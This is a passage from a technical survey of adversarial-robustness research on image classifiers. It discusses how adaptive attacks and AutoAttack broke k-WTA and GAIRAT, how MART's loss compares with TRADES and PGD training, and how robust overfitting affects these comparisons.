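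Two of the four white-box attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, minimise the ℓ2 distance, but the paper scored them under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Suppose an attacker can fool a network either by changing ten pixel values by 20/255 or by changing all 3,072 values by 4/255. The ℓ2 distances are about 0.25 and 0.87, so minimising ℓ2 distance favours the first change. That change exceeds the ℓ∞ limit and counts as a failure, although the second would have been allowed. A proper ℓ∞ attack should therefore do much better than an ℓ2 attack in this test. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of attack often scored only a few points apart, which suggests that the ℓ∞ attacks performed poorly.

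### Plateaus and jumps

Tramèr and colleagues attacked two networks that Xiao and colleagues had released, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Both were ResNet-18s with γ = 0.1, and the perturbation limit was ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

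*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries returned the last image on the attack's path even if it was not adversarial, discarding any adversarial examples found earlier. The last image is usually one of the best when the loss is smooth, but when the loss swings this much, it may be no better than many of the earlier images.

Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. The plot covers changes of at most 0.1% to the input, yet even in that range the gap stays roughly constant on a series of plateaus and jumps suddenly between them. A single step of the original PGD attack, 0.003 per pixel value, is larger than the plot's whole range.

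Over the distances that matter to an attacker, the jumps cause much of the change in the loss, and the gradient doesn't reflect them. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps could make a network less robust than an ordinary one, by causing errors on inputs that an ordinary network would classify correctly and with high confidence.

### Measuring the slope over a wider area

An attacker can get around the jumps by measuring how the loss changes over a larger distance. Suppose the loss depends on a single number and has a slope of −20 on every plateau. Each plateau is 0.01 wide and ends with an upward jump of 0.5. Across one plateau and one jump, the loss falls by 0.2 and rises by 0.5, so the overall slope is 0.3/0.01 = +30. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore goes the wrong way, but can find the right direction by comparing the losses at two points 0.1 apart, which differ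 by 3.

An image has thousands of values, so the attacker has to make this comparison in many directions. One way is to replace the loss with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

L̄(x) = E[L(x + δ)]

Here δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The averaged loss has no jumps, because a small shift in x carries only a few of the noisy copies across an edge. The attacker can estimate its gradient from loss values alone, by averaging this quantity over many draws of δ:

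δ · [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] / 2σ²

Each pair of copies shows how the loss changes in one random direction. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get more weight, and their weighted average points the way the loss rises over the whole neighbourhood.

The attack on k-WTA took 100 steps. Each step used 20,000 noisy copies of the image, in 10,000 pairs with opposite noise, which gave about three directions for every pixel value. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to ε, so it covered the whole region open to the attacker. In total the attack needed two million evaluations per image, 2,000 times as many as the decision-based attack in the first k-WTA paper.

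Tramèr and colleagues call this a black-box attack that estimates gradients from differences between loss values, known as finite differences. However, their printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the noisy copies. The two methods give the same answer for a smooth loss but can differ when the loss has jumps. In the example above, every gradient is −20, so the average is also −20 and still points the wrong way. In a real network, the gradients vary from plateau to plateau, and averaging them may cancel much of the error, but it still leaves out the jumps.

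Xiao and colleagues had not expected averaging to work, because k-WTA has no randomness, but the new attack introduces randomness by adding noise to the image. It also doesn't need a smooth approximation of k-WTA.

### The results, and why adversarial training didn't help

The attack reduced the ordinarily trained network from 13.1% accuracy to 0%. It reduced the adversarially trained one, for which Tramèr and colleagues give a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, to 0.16%. (The k-WTA paper lists 50.7%.)

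This is far worse than adversarial training achieves with ReLU. Xiao and colleagues had reported 43.6% for the ReLU version of this network, which Tramèr and colleagues didn't re-test. But Croce and Hein measured 44.04% under AutoAttack for Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network, so weak testing can't explain the difference. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

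The likely reason is that the training attack failed in the same way as the test attack. Xiao and colleagues used eight-step PGD, which follows the gradient of one plateau after another and rarely finds the worst images within ε. The network therefore learned to classify the images that PGD reached, but did not train on the much worse ones it missed. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the k-WTA network's clean accuracy from 89.3% to 78.9% and raised its robust accuracy only from 0% to 0.16%.

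Athalye and colleagues had seen a similar effect with thermometer encoding: adversarially trained networks were less robust with it than without it. Tramèr and colleagues found several more cases among the thirteen defences they tested. They conclude that a defence's designers need a strong adaptive attack for training as well as testing.

### AutoAttack finds the same weakness

Croce and Hein included a k-WTA network in their tests of AutoAttack. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, the figure that Xiao and colleagues gave for a PGD-trained DenseNet-121. The table compares the k-WTA network with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Their perturbation limits are nearly equal, at 0.031 for k-WTA and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the other network.

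| Attack | k-WTA | PGD-trained, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.28% | 87.14% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| APGD-T | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB-T | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four together | 18.50% | 44.04% |

The three attacks that use gradients gave almost the same result on the ReLU network, where Square Attack was the weakest. On the k-WTA network, accuracy ranged from 20.44% to 79.28% depending on the attack, and k-WTA was the only non-randomised CIFAR-10 defence tested by Croce and Hein against which Square Attack was the strongest. FAB-T didn't fool the k-WTA network on any image it had classified correctly before the attack. FAB-T uses the gradient to locate the nearest decision boundary, so a gradient that is valid only on a tiny plateau misdirects it.

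AutoAttack would have exposed the problem without an attack designed for k-WTA. But it left 18.50% accuracy, while the attack designed for k-WTA left almost none. The two tests used different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Tramèr and colleagues report the same pattern elsewhere. AutoAttack's published results covered four of the thirteen defences they examined, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely.

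### Black-box attacks with a substitute network

Tramèr and colleagues' attack needs millions of evaluations. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) asked whether k-WTA offers more protection against attackers who don't know the network's weights. They tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They didn't use adversarial training on any of the networks because they wanted to measure each defence on its own.

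All the attacks were transfer attacks that used a small ReLU network as the substitute. In the simpler version, the attacker trains the substitute on the original training images and their true labels. In the adaptive version, the attacker replaces the true labels with the target's predictions, so that the substitute learns to copy the target's decisions. Over four rounds, the attacker also adds slightly altered images and labels them the same way.

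The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted momentum attacks, which were the most effective against the undefended network. The first column gives the percentage of the training images available to the attacker.

| Attacker | Undefended | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 100% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Target's labels, 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| Target's labels, 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| Target's labels, 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
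| Target's labels, 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| Target's labels, 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA made no difference against attackers who couldn't query the target network, and usually made the network more vulnerable to those who could. When the attacker had all the training images, using the target's labels instead of the true ones lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 12.5 points and the k-WTA network's by 25.0.

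Mahmood and colleagues describe k-WTA as about equal to or slightly worse than no defence. They attribute its lower CIFAR-10 scores to the network's clean accuracy, which was 5.3 points below that of the undefended network, and trace that difference to the use of different software libraries. A difference that small can't explain the gaps of 24 to 26 points in the middle rows. The differences were smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack with all the training images and the target's labels left the undefended network with 11.1% accuracy and the k-WTA network with 6.3%.

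These results also weaken Xiao and colleagues' earlier conclusion that k-WTA and ReLU networks have largely separate adversarial examples. That conclusion was based on attacks transferring poorly between the two, but here, examples from a ReLU substitute worked at least as well against k-WTA in most cases.

The study left out attacks that only query the target, such as Square Attack, so it provides little evidence of how vulnerable k-WTA is to them. One reason for leaving them out was that a little randomness in a defence can stop them, but that doesn't apply to k-WTA, which has no randomness.

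### Lessons from the thirteen defences

All thirteen attacks used existing techniques. The designers of the defences had mostly failed to adapt those techniques, often reusing an "adaptive" attack built for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every group of designers before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping attacks simple, because it's easier to find out why a simple attack fails. One defence they attacked rejected an image if its classification changed under random noise, or if an attack needed too many steps to change it. Its designers had tested it with a sum of four losses, which are hard to raise together, and their version of PGD left out the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then moved it back towards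 the original image until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the attacks.

The loss also has to match the attacker's goal. Another defence used a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the highest score. This lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of PGD adversarial training. They thought a much stronger attack was unlikely, partly because more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

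"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" warns against using its attacks as a standard test. For any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, so stopping old attacks is only a basic check.

They also argued that no automated tool could replace this work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) showed that a tool could do part of it. The tool searches combinations of known attacks, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with a smooth approximation. One of the attacks it can use estimates gradients from queries, as the attack on k-WTA did. Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. They still left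 people to invent new kinds of attack.

### Gradient masking and sparsity

The attacks show that k-WTA made adversarial examples harder to find but didn't remove them, since nearly every test image still had one within ε. Finding them did take more computation: the averaging attack needed two million evaluations, while PGD-20 computes only 20 gradients per image. But Square Attack had already reduced a k-WTA network's accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries per image, so the extra computation gave limited protection.

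The results are much weaker evidence about sparsity, because an activation function can be sparse without causing jumps. If k-WTA also subtracted the largest losing value from each winner, the layer in the earlier example, with k = 2 and the values (3, 2.01, 2.00, −1), would output (1, 0.01, 0, 0) before the two middle values swap and (1, 0, 0.01, 0) after. With the same weights as before, the next layer's sum would fall from 1.05 to 0.95, whereas with ordinary k-WTA it falls from 13.05 to −7.05. The layer would be just as sparse, but PGD could follow its gradient in both training and testing.

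The attacks on k-WTA don't show whether such a layer would be more robust than ReLU. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of many of the techniques they studied may improve robustness, but that showing this requires a strong adaptive attack. MeanSparse, a later method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations, improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

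## April 2020: MART, which gives misclassified examples more weight

PGD training and TRADES apply the same loss to every training image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) argued that the loss should depend on whether the network classifies the clean image correctly. An attack is supposed to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but adversarial training also attacks images that the network already misclassifies. The paper's method, Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training (MART), treats these images differently from those the network classifies correctly.

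### The motivating experiment

Wang and colleagues first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. It classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They picked out the 13% it got wrong, about 6,500 images, and the same number that it got right. They then retrained the same network several times, each time handling one of the two sets differently and using PGD training as usual on all other images. The table gives the effect on test accuracy under PGD-20, which the paper shows as curves.

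| Change | Made to the misclassified set | Made to the correctly classified set |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the clean images, with no attack | Large drop | Slight effect |
| Attack with FGSM instead of PGD | Almost no change | Drop |
| Add a KL term to the loss, as in TRADES | Large gain | Smaller gain |

For the misclassified images, the choice of loss mattered more than the strength of the attack, as long as there was some attack. A weak attack may be enough because the network already gets these images wrong, so its loss on them is high to begin with.

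Wang and colleagues mention an earlier finding that removing a small share of the training images doesn't reduce robustness, and say this is apparently untrue of misclassified images. But they kept training on the clean versions of those images, which is a different test from removing them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, ranked by how often the network got them wrong during training. Accuracy under attack rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%.

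The two results are compatible. Training on hard images without attacking them may teach the network to rely on details that an attacker can easily change, which could be worse than leaving the images out. Lee and colleagues also found that robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the hard training images. They conclude that adversarial training fits such images only by memorising their labels.

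### From counting errors to a loss

Wang and colleagues derived their loss from a count of errors. Let h(x) be the class that the network predicts for an image x, let x′ be the attacked copy, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The usual robust error is the average of 1[h(x′) ≠ y]. For misclassified images, they add a second count, 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)], which is 1 if the attack changes the network's answer. For correctly classified images, h(x) equals y, so the second count would only repeat the first, and they leave it out. The full count for one image is

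1[h(x′) ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples" argues that when a network misclassifies the clean image, requiring it to classify the attacked copy correctly may be too demanding, so training should at least make its answer stable. The error count is 0 for an image that the network classifies correctly even under attack and 1 for an image that it classifies correctly until attacked. A wrong answer on the clean image also counts 1 if it stays the same under attack, but 2 if it changes.

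As in TRADES, training needs a smooth replacement for the count, here one for each of the three indicators.

**Is the attacked copy misclassified?** In place of 1[h(x′) ≠ y], MART uses a boosted cross-entropy (BCE):

BCE = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′))

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. Suppose the right class has a probability of 0.4. If the other two classes have 0.5 and 0.1, the prediction is wrong and the BCE is 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61. If they have 0.3 each, the prediction is right and the BCE is 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.27. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. With only two classes the two parts are equal, so the BCE is twice the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues chose it because attacked images need a stronger classifier, and they say other boosted losses might work.

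**Does the attack change the answer?** In place of 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)], MART uses KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), the stability term from TRADES.

MART replaces the indicator 1[h(x) ≠ y], which is 1 when the network misclassifies the clean image and 0 otherwise, with 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network gives the right class. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the indicator jumps from 1 to 0, but 1 − p_y(x) only falls from 0.55 to 0.45. This term is also part of the training loss, so the network can lower the loss by becoming more confident in the right class on the clean image.

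Together, these give the MART loss, where β is the paper's λ:

BCE(p(x′), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

At β = 5, MART gives a KL weight of 0.25 to an image that the network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.95, compared with 5 in TRADES. MART also has no separate cross-entropy term for the clean image.

The training loop is otherwise the same as in PGD adversarial training, with ten attack steps of size ε/4 on the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

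### The three losses on two images

Two hypothetical images, A and B, show how the losses differ. There are three possible classes, and class 1 is correct for both images. The network classifies A correctly until it is attacked, but misclassifies B even before the attack.

| | Clean output | Attacked output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.2085 |
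| Image B | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.0452 |

For image A, the KL divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1). The losses are then:

| Loss | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | −ln 0.7 + 6 × 0.2085 = 1.61 | −ln 0.2 + 6 × 0.0452 = 1.88 |
| MART, β = 5 | −ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 + 5 × 0.2085 × 0.3 = 1.92 | −ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.0452 × 0.8 = 4.09 |

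MART has the highest loss on image B, the misclassified one, and the largest difference between the losses on the two images. But its loss on B is only 2.1 times its loss on A, compared with 2.5 times for PGD training and 1.2 times for TRADES. The weighted KL term is smaller for B (0.18) than for A (0.31). Although the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the KL divergence falls by almost four-fifths, because the attack hardly changes an answer that was already wrong. Most of MART's extra loss on B comes from the boosted cross-entropy.

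Training follows the gradient, so it also matters how fast each loss falls as the logit of the right class rises on the attacked copy. For images A and B, the rates are 0.6 and 0.9 for PGD training, 1.8 and 0.6 for TRADES, and 1.45 and 1.7 for MART. TRADES pushes three times as hard on the attacked copy of A as on that of B, although its clean term also helps correct B. MART pushes hard on both but slightly harder on B, so it shifts the emphasis towards misclassified images compared with TRADES.

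### Which parts of the loss matter

Wang and colleagues examined what each part of the loss contributes by training ResNet-18 networks with parts removed or replaced. They used β = 6 and tested the networks with PGD-20.

- Removing the weight 1 − p_y(x), the KL term or both lowered robust accuracy considerably. The weight helped throughout training. The KL term helped mainly after 80 passes through the data, by reducing overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones.
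- Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary kind lowered robust accuracy throughout. Computing it on clean images instead of attacked ones led to severe overfitting late in training.
- Attacking the KL divergence during training, as TRADES does, brought no benefit over attacking the cross-entropy.
- Applying the weighted KL term to a random half, three-quarters or all of the training images raised robust accuracy step by step.

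The first of these tests removes the weight, which is always below 1, so it also makes the KL term larger overall. If the weight averaged 0.4, removing it would be roughly like raising β from 6 to 15. Some of the drop could therefore come from too much emphasis on stability rather than from losing the focus on misclassified images.

They also varied β from 0.5 to 50. MART's robust accuracy changed less than that of TRADES and was higher at every setting. The two formulas help explain this. TRADES gets all its robustness from the term that β multiplies, while MART also trains on attacked images through the boosted cross-entropy.

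### ResNet-18 results, and a borrowed baseline

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. CW is a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that uses PGD to raise the highest wrong logit relative to the right one.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.44% | 61.89% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| TRADES, β = 4 | 82.90% | 62.82% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
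| MART, β = 5 | 83.07% | 65.65% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

MART beat TRADES by 5.3 points under PGD-20 and 6.6 under CW, with almost the same clean accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 the gain was smaller, with MART scoring 96.48% under PGD-20 and the other two about 94.6%.

The TRADES figures for clean images and PGD-20 exactly match the TRADES paper's row for β = 4. Results in that paper varied by about 0.2 points from run to run, so a newly trained network would be very unlikely to match both figures to the second decimal place. Wang and colleagues probably copied these two numbers, though they say only that they set up the other methods as in the original papers.

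If so, the two networks were trained differently. The TRADES paper used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for its ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues used 0.01 for this comparison, with a weight decay of 0.0035, more than 17 times the 0.0002 in their own ablations. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. The test attacks were nearly the same, with step sizes of 0.003 and about 0.0031.

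These settings seem to matter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trained both methods on ResNet-18 with the learning rate and weight decay from the MART comparison. TRADES reached 84.00% on clean images and 52.66% under 100-step PGD, better on both measures than in the table above, even though the attack took more steps. MART scored 82.28% and 53.50%, so it led by only 0.8 points under PGD and trailed by 1.7 points on clean images.

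### WRN-34-10 results

Wang and colleagues reported two sets of results for the larger network. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy at any point in training, which each method reached just after the first cut in the learning rate. "Last" is the accuracy at the end of training.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best / last | PGD-100, best / last | CW, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% / 49.31% | 51.55% / 49.03% | 50.73% / 48.47% |
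| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% / 53.16% | 55.68% / 51.27% | 51.98% / 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% / 57.39% | 57.88% / 55.04% | 54.58% / 54.53% |

MART scored highest in every column measuring accuracy under attack. Under PGD-20, its lead over TRADES was 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.2 at the last, because TRADES lost more robust accuracy late in training. If training is stopped at the best checkpoint, MART's advantage is therefore about half what the last-epoch figures suggest. MART also looks less resistant to overfitting under the longer attack. Between the two checkpoints, it lost 1.2 points under PGD-20 but 2.8 under PGD-100, slightly more than PGD training lost.

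Some numbers in the PGD row may also come from another paper. Its clean accuracy of 87.30% and FGSM accuracy of 56.10% match what Mądry and colleagues published for their wide network. But that network scored 45.8% under PGD-20, well below either figure here, so the row probably combines results from two networks.

### Checks for gradient masking

Wang and colleagues offered three pieces of evidence that MART doesn't mask gradients. PGD-20 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 55.57%, further than FGSM, which lowered it to 65.65%. White-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks. They also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values at nearby points, as the attack on k-WTA did. They say it didn't lower accuracy further than PGD did, but they give no figures.

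The transfer test is weak evidence against gradient masking. It used adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 trained separately on the original images, and MART scored 82.70% on them, only 0.4 points below its clean accuracy. An attack with so little effect would look weaker than PGD against almost any network, whether or not the network masks its gradients.

Later in 2020, *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the MART paper, described a form of gradient masking that these checks miss. It starts from the gap that an attack like CW is designed to widen, the highest wrong logit minus the right one. The gradient of this gap has one part that raises the wrong logit and another that lowers the right one. If the second part is much larger, it can steer the attack in a direction where the right logit falls but the wrong ones fall too, so the answer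 never changes, even though another direction might have changed it.

Their attack targets one part of the gap for 20 steps, switching parts at each restart, and then targets the whole gap for 80 steps. On wide networks trained with each method, MART's accuracy fell from 55.84% under PGD to 51.50% under this attack, and that of TRADES fell from 54.98% to 52.74%, which put TRADES ahead. AutoAttack also put TRADES ahead, both in this study and in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024). MART remained well ahead of PGD training, and Ma and colleagues didn't count it among the six defences most affected.

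### Other methods that treat examples unequally

MART is one of several methods that vary the training from one image to the next, and several of the others did much worse under strong attacks. Ding and colleagues proposed one of these, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, in 2018. MMA varies the size of the attack. For each correctly classified image, it looks for the smallest change that fools the network and trains on the result. If the network already misclassifies an image, MMA trains on the clean version, which sharply reduced robustness in the MART paper's first experiment. Ma and colleagues measured MMA's accuracy at 47.96% under PGD but 43.82% under their own attack, slightly below the 44.70% of ordinary PGD training.

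GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), weights each image's loss by how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify the image. With ten steps and the weighting function at its neutral setting, the weight is near 1 for an image misclassified at once, 0.5 for one that takes five steps, and less than 0.0001 for one still classified correctly after all ten. This weighting is far more extreme than MART's, which applies only to the KL term and leaves the full boosted cross-entropy on every attacked image. On WRN-32-10, GAIRAT raised the best accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points.

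Most of this gain was not real. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by ten when computing the attack, which gave PGD a more useful gradient. GAIRAT's accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same scaling weakened the attack against a PGD-trained network, whose accuracy under the normal attack was 46.73%. Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's inflated accuracy to a subtle form of gradient masking caused by the weights. The usual check, running the attack for longer, had missed the problem because 200 PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. In the ResNet-18 tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, GAIRAT scored 54.81% under PGD but 33.35% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.90% for PGD training without weights.

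Wang, Liu and colleagues thought that counting steps was part of the problem, because the count depends on the path the attack takes and has only a few possible values. Their method, MAIL, sets the weight from the probability of the right class minus that of the most likely wrong class on the attacked image. Added to PGD training, MAIL raised accuracy under PGD from 48.91% to 55.25%, but accuracy under AutoAttack went from 44.90% to 44.22%, so the apparent gain again disappeared. Added to TRADES, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.10% to 50.60% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. Weighting can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the loss it is combined with.

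Later designers paid more attention to strong attacks. Fakorede, Nirala and Atsague (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, weight each image by how vulnerable it is and how much information the attack destroys, and report their clearest gains against strong attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) instead varies the limit ε for each image. It reports beating GAIRAT by almost 12 points under AutoAttack, but GAIRAT was easy to beat because it had fallen so far behind unweighted training.

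### Should hard images get more weight at all?

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, argue that MART and PGD training cause overfitting because their attacks raise the loss for the true label, which moves a misclassified image further into the wrong class. Suppose a linear classifier answers +1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and an image with the label +1 lies at (0.4, 0.5). With ε = 0.1, the attack moves it to (0.3, 0.4), and training then has to move the boundary a long way to classify it correctly. Their method instead raises the loss for the label that the network predicts, so it moves the image to (0.5, 0.6), just across the boundary on the correct side. They report better generalisation than other adversarial training methods, with comparable robustness.

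They also criticise MART's KL term because, like that of TRADES, it rewards a model for giving the same answer on clean and attacked images even when that answer is wrong. MART's boosted cross-entropy counters this by pushing the model towards the true label. For image B above, its pull on the right-class logit is 1.3. The KL term adds only 0.4, which falls to zero once the attacked output matches the clean one.

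Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, recommend nearly the opposite of MART. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the average probability the network assigned to the correct class under attack during training. They then changed the weight of the KL term in TRADES, normally 6, for either the hardest or the easiest 30% of images. Lowering the weight on the hardest images increased clean accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on the easiest. Raising it on the easiest images increased robustness more, and reduced clean accuracy less, than raising it on the hardest. They therefore advise a smaller KL weight for hard images and a larger one for easy images, noting that even people find many of the hardest images difficult to recognise.

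## 2020 and after: the methods compared under the same attacks and training settings

When TRADES and MART were introduced, TRADES beat PGD training by 9.6 points under PGD-20, and MART beat TRADES by 5.3 points on a smaller network. Those tests used weak attacks, and the networks compared had probably been trained differently. From 2020 on, researchers re-tested the released networks with AutoAttack and also trained new networks with each method under the same settings. In these later tests, TRADES usually leads PGD training by one or two points on CIFAR-10, and MART's lead over TRADES disappears.

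### The released networks under AutoAttack

*AutoAttack*, the public page for Croce and Hein's (2020) attack code, lists the robust accuracy that each paper reported next to the figure that AutoAttack measured. Two other networks on the list help with the comparison. Carmon and colleagues trained the first in 2019 with the TRADES loss and extra unlabelled images. The released MART network has the same architecture as theirs and was also trained with extra images. Rice, Wong and Kolter used PGD training for the second in 2020, and it is twice as wide as the network in the TRADES paper.

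| Released network | Architecture | Extra images | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | No | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| PGD training (Rice and colleagues) | WRN-34-20 | No | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | No | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| TRADES loss (Carmon and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
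| MART | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 87.50% | 65.04% | 56.29% | 8.75 |

The fall for Mądry and colleagues' network is smaller when measured from their own reported figure of 45.8%, which is only 1.8 points above the AutoAttack figure. The 47.04% is the TRADES paper's measurement.

The TRADES figure of 56.43% already came from an attack with 1,000 steps, so too few steps can't explain the fall. In Croce and Hein's results for each attack, the TRADES network scored 55.28% under APGD-CE, which raises the cross-entropy loss, and 53.10% under APGD-T, which targets one wrong class at a time. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came from changing the quantity the attack maximises. Rice and colleagues' network shows the same pattern, with 57.00% under APGD-CE and 53.43% under APGD-T. Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on all three networks trained without extra images, so this check gives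 no sign of gradient masking.

MART's reported robust accuracy is 2.5 points higher than that of Carmon and colleagues' network, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 3.2 points lower. The drop from the reported figure to the AutoAttack figure is almost three times as large for MART.

The public RobustBench leaderboard can mislead about how these methods compare, because the networks were not all trained on the same data. In April 2026, it ranked the MART network 54th of 99 entries, the TRADES network 67th and Mądry and colleagues' network 79th. The k-winners-take-all network was 94th, with a best known robust accuracy of 7.40%. Of the first three, only the MART network had extra training images. In the matched runs described below, extra images added 6 to 8 points to each method, about twice the 3.2 points by which MART leads TRADES on the leaderboard.

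On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the TRADES paper showed TRADES almost level with PGD adversarial training, but TRADES had a larger advantage under AutoAttack. The released TRADES network kept 92.81% accuracy, and the PGD-trained one kept 88.50%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest attack on both. It lowered accuracy by 2.0 points more than the best gradient attack on the PGD-trained network and by 0.6 points more on the TRADES network, which is a mild sign of gradient masking. The cause may be the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network's first layer, since a pixel below the threshold has no gradient.

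### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Released networks differ in many ways besides their loss, including when training stopped. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images tends to peak soon after a cut in the learning rate and then fall, even though the network keeps improving on attacked training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter addressed the problem with early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images for validation, attacks them with PGD during training, and keeps the weights that had the highest accuracy on the attacked images. They concluded that plain PGD training with early stopping can match the best methods of the time, including TRADES.

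Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found this conclusion odd because the TRADES code also stops early. It lowers the learning rate after 75 passes through the data and ends training after 76. Mądry and colleagues had trained for 200 passes without early stopping, so the TRADES paper's headline comparison was between a network stopped near its peak and one that had probably trained well past its peak.

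Rice and colleagues' network is slightly more accurate under AutoAttack than the released TRADES network, at 53.42% against 53.08%, but it is twice as wide. When Pang and colleagues used PGD training with Rice and colleagues' main settings on a network the same size as the TRADES one, it reached 52.19%, 0.9 points below the TRADES network.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, dispute the conclusion. When they applied early stopping to both methods, TRADES still led by 1.1 points. On either view, early stopping accounts for part of the original 9.6-point lead, and the dispute is only about whether the last point or so is real.

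But early stopping can't explain all of the difference. Pang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained models were much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping, so something else in the settings had changed.

### Weight decay and other training details

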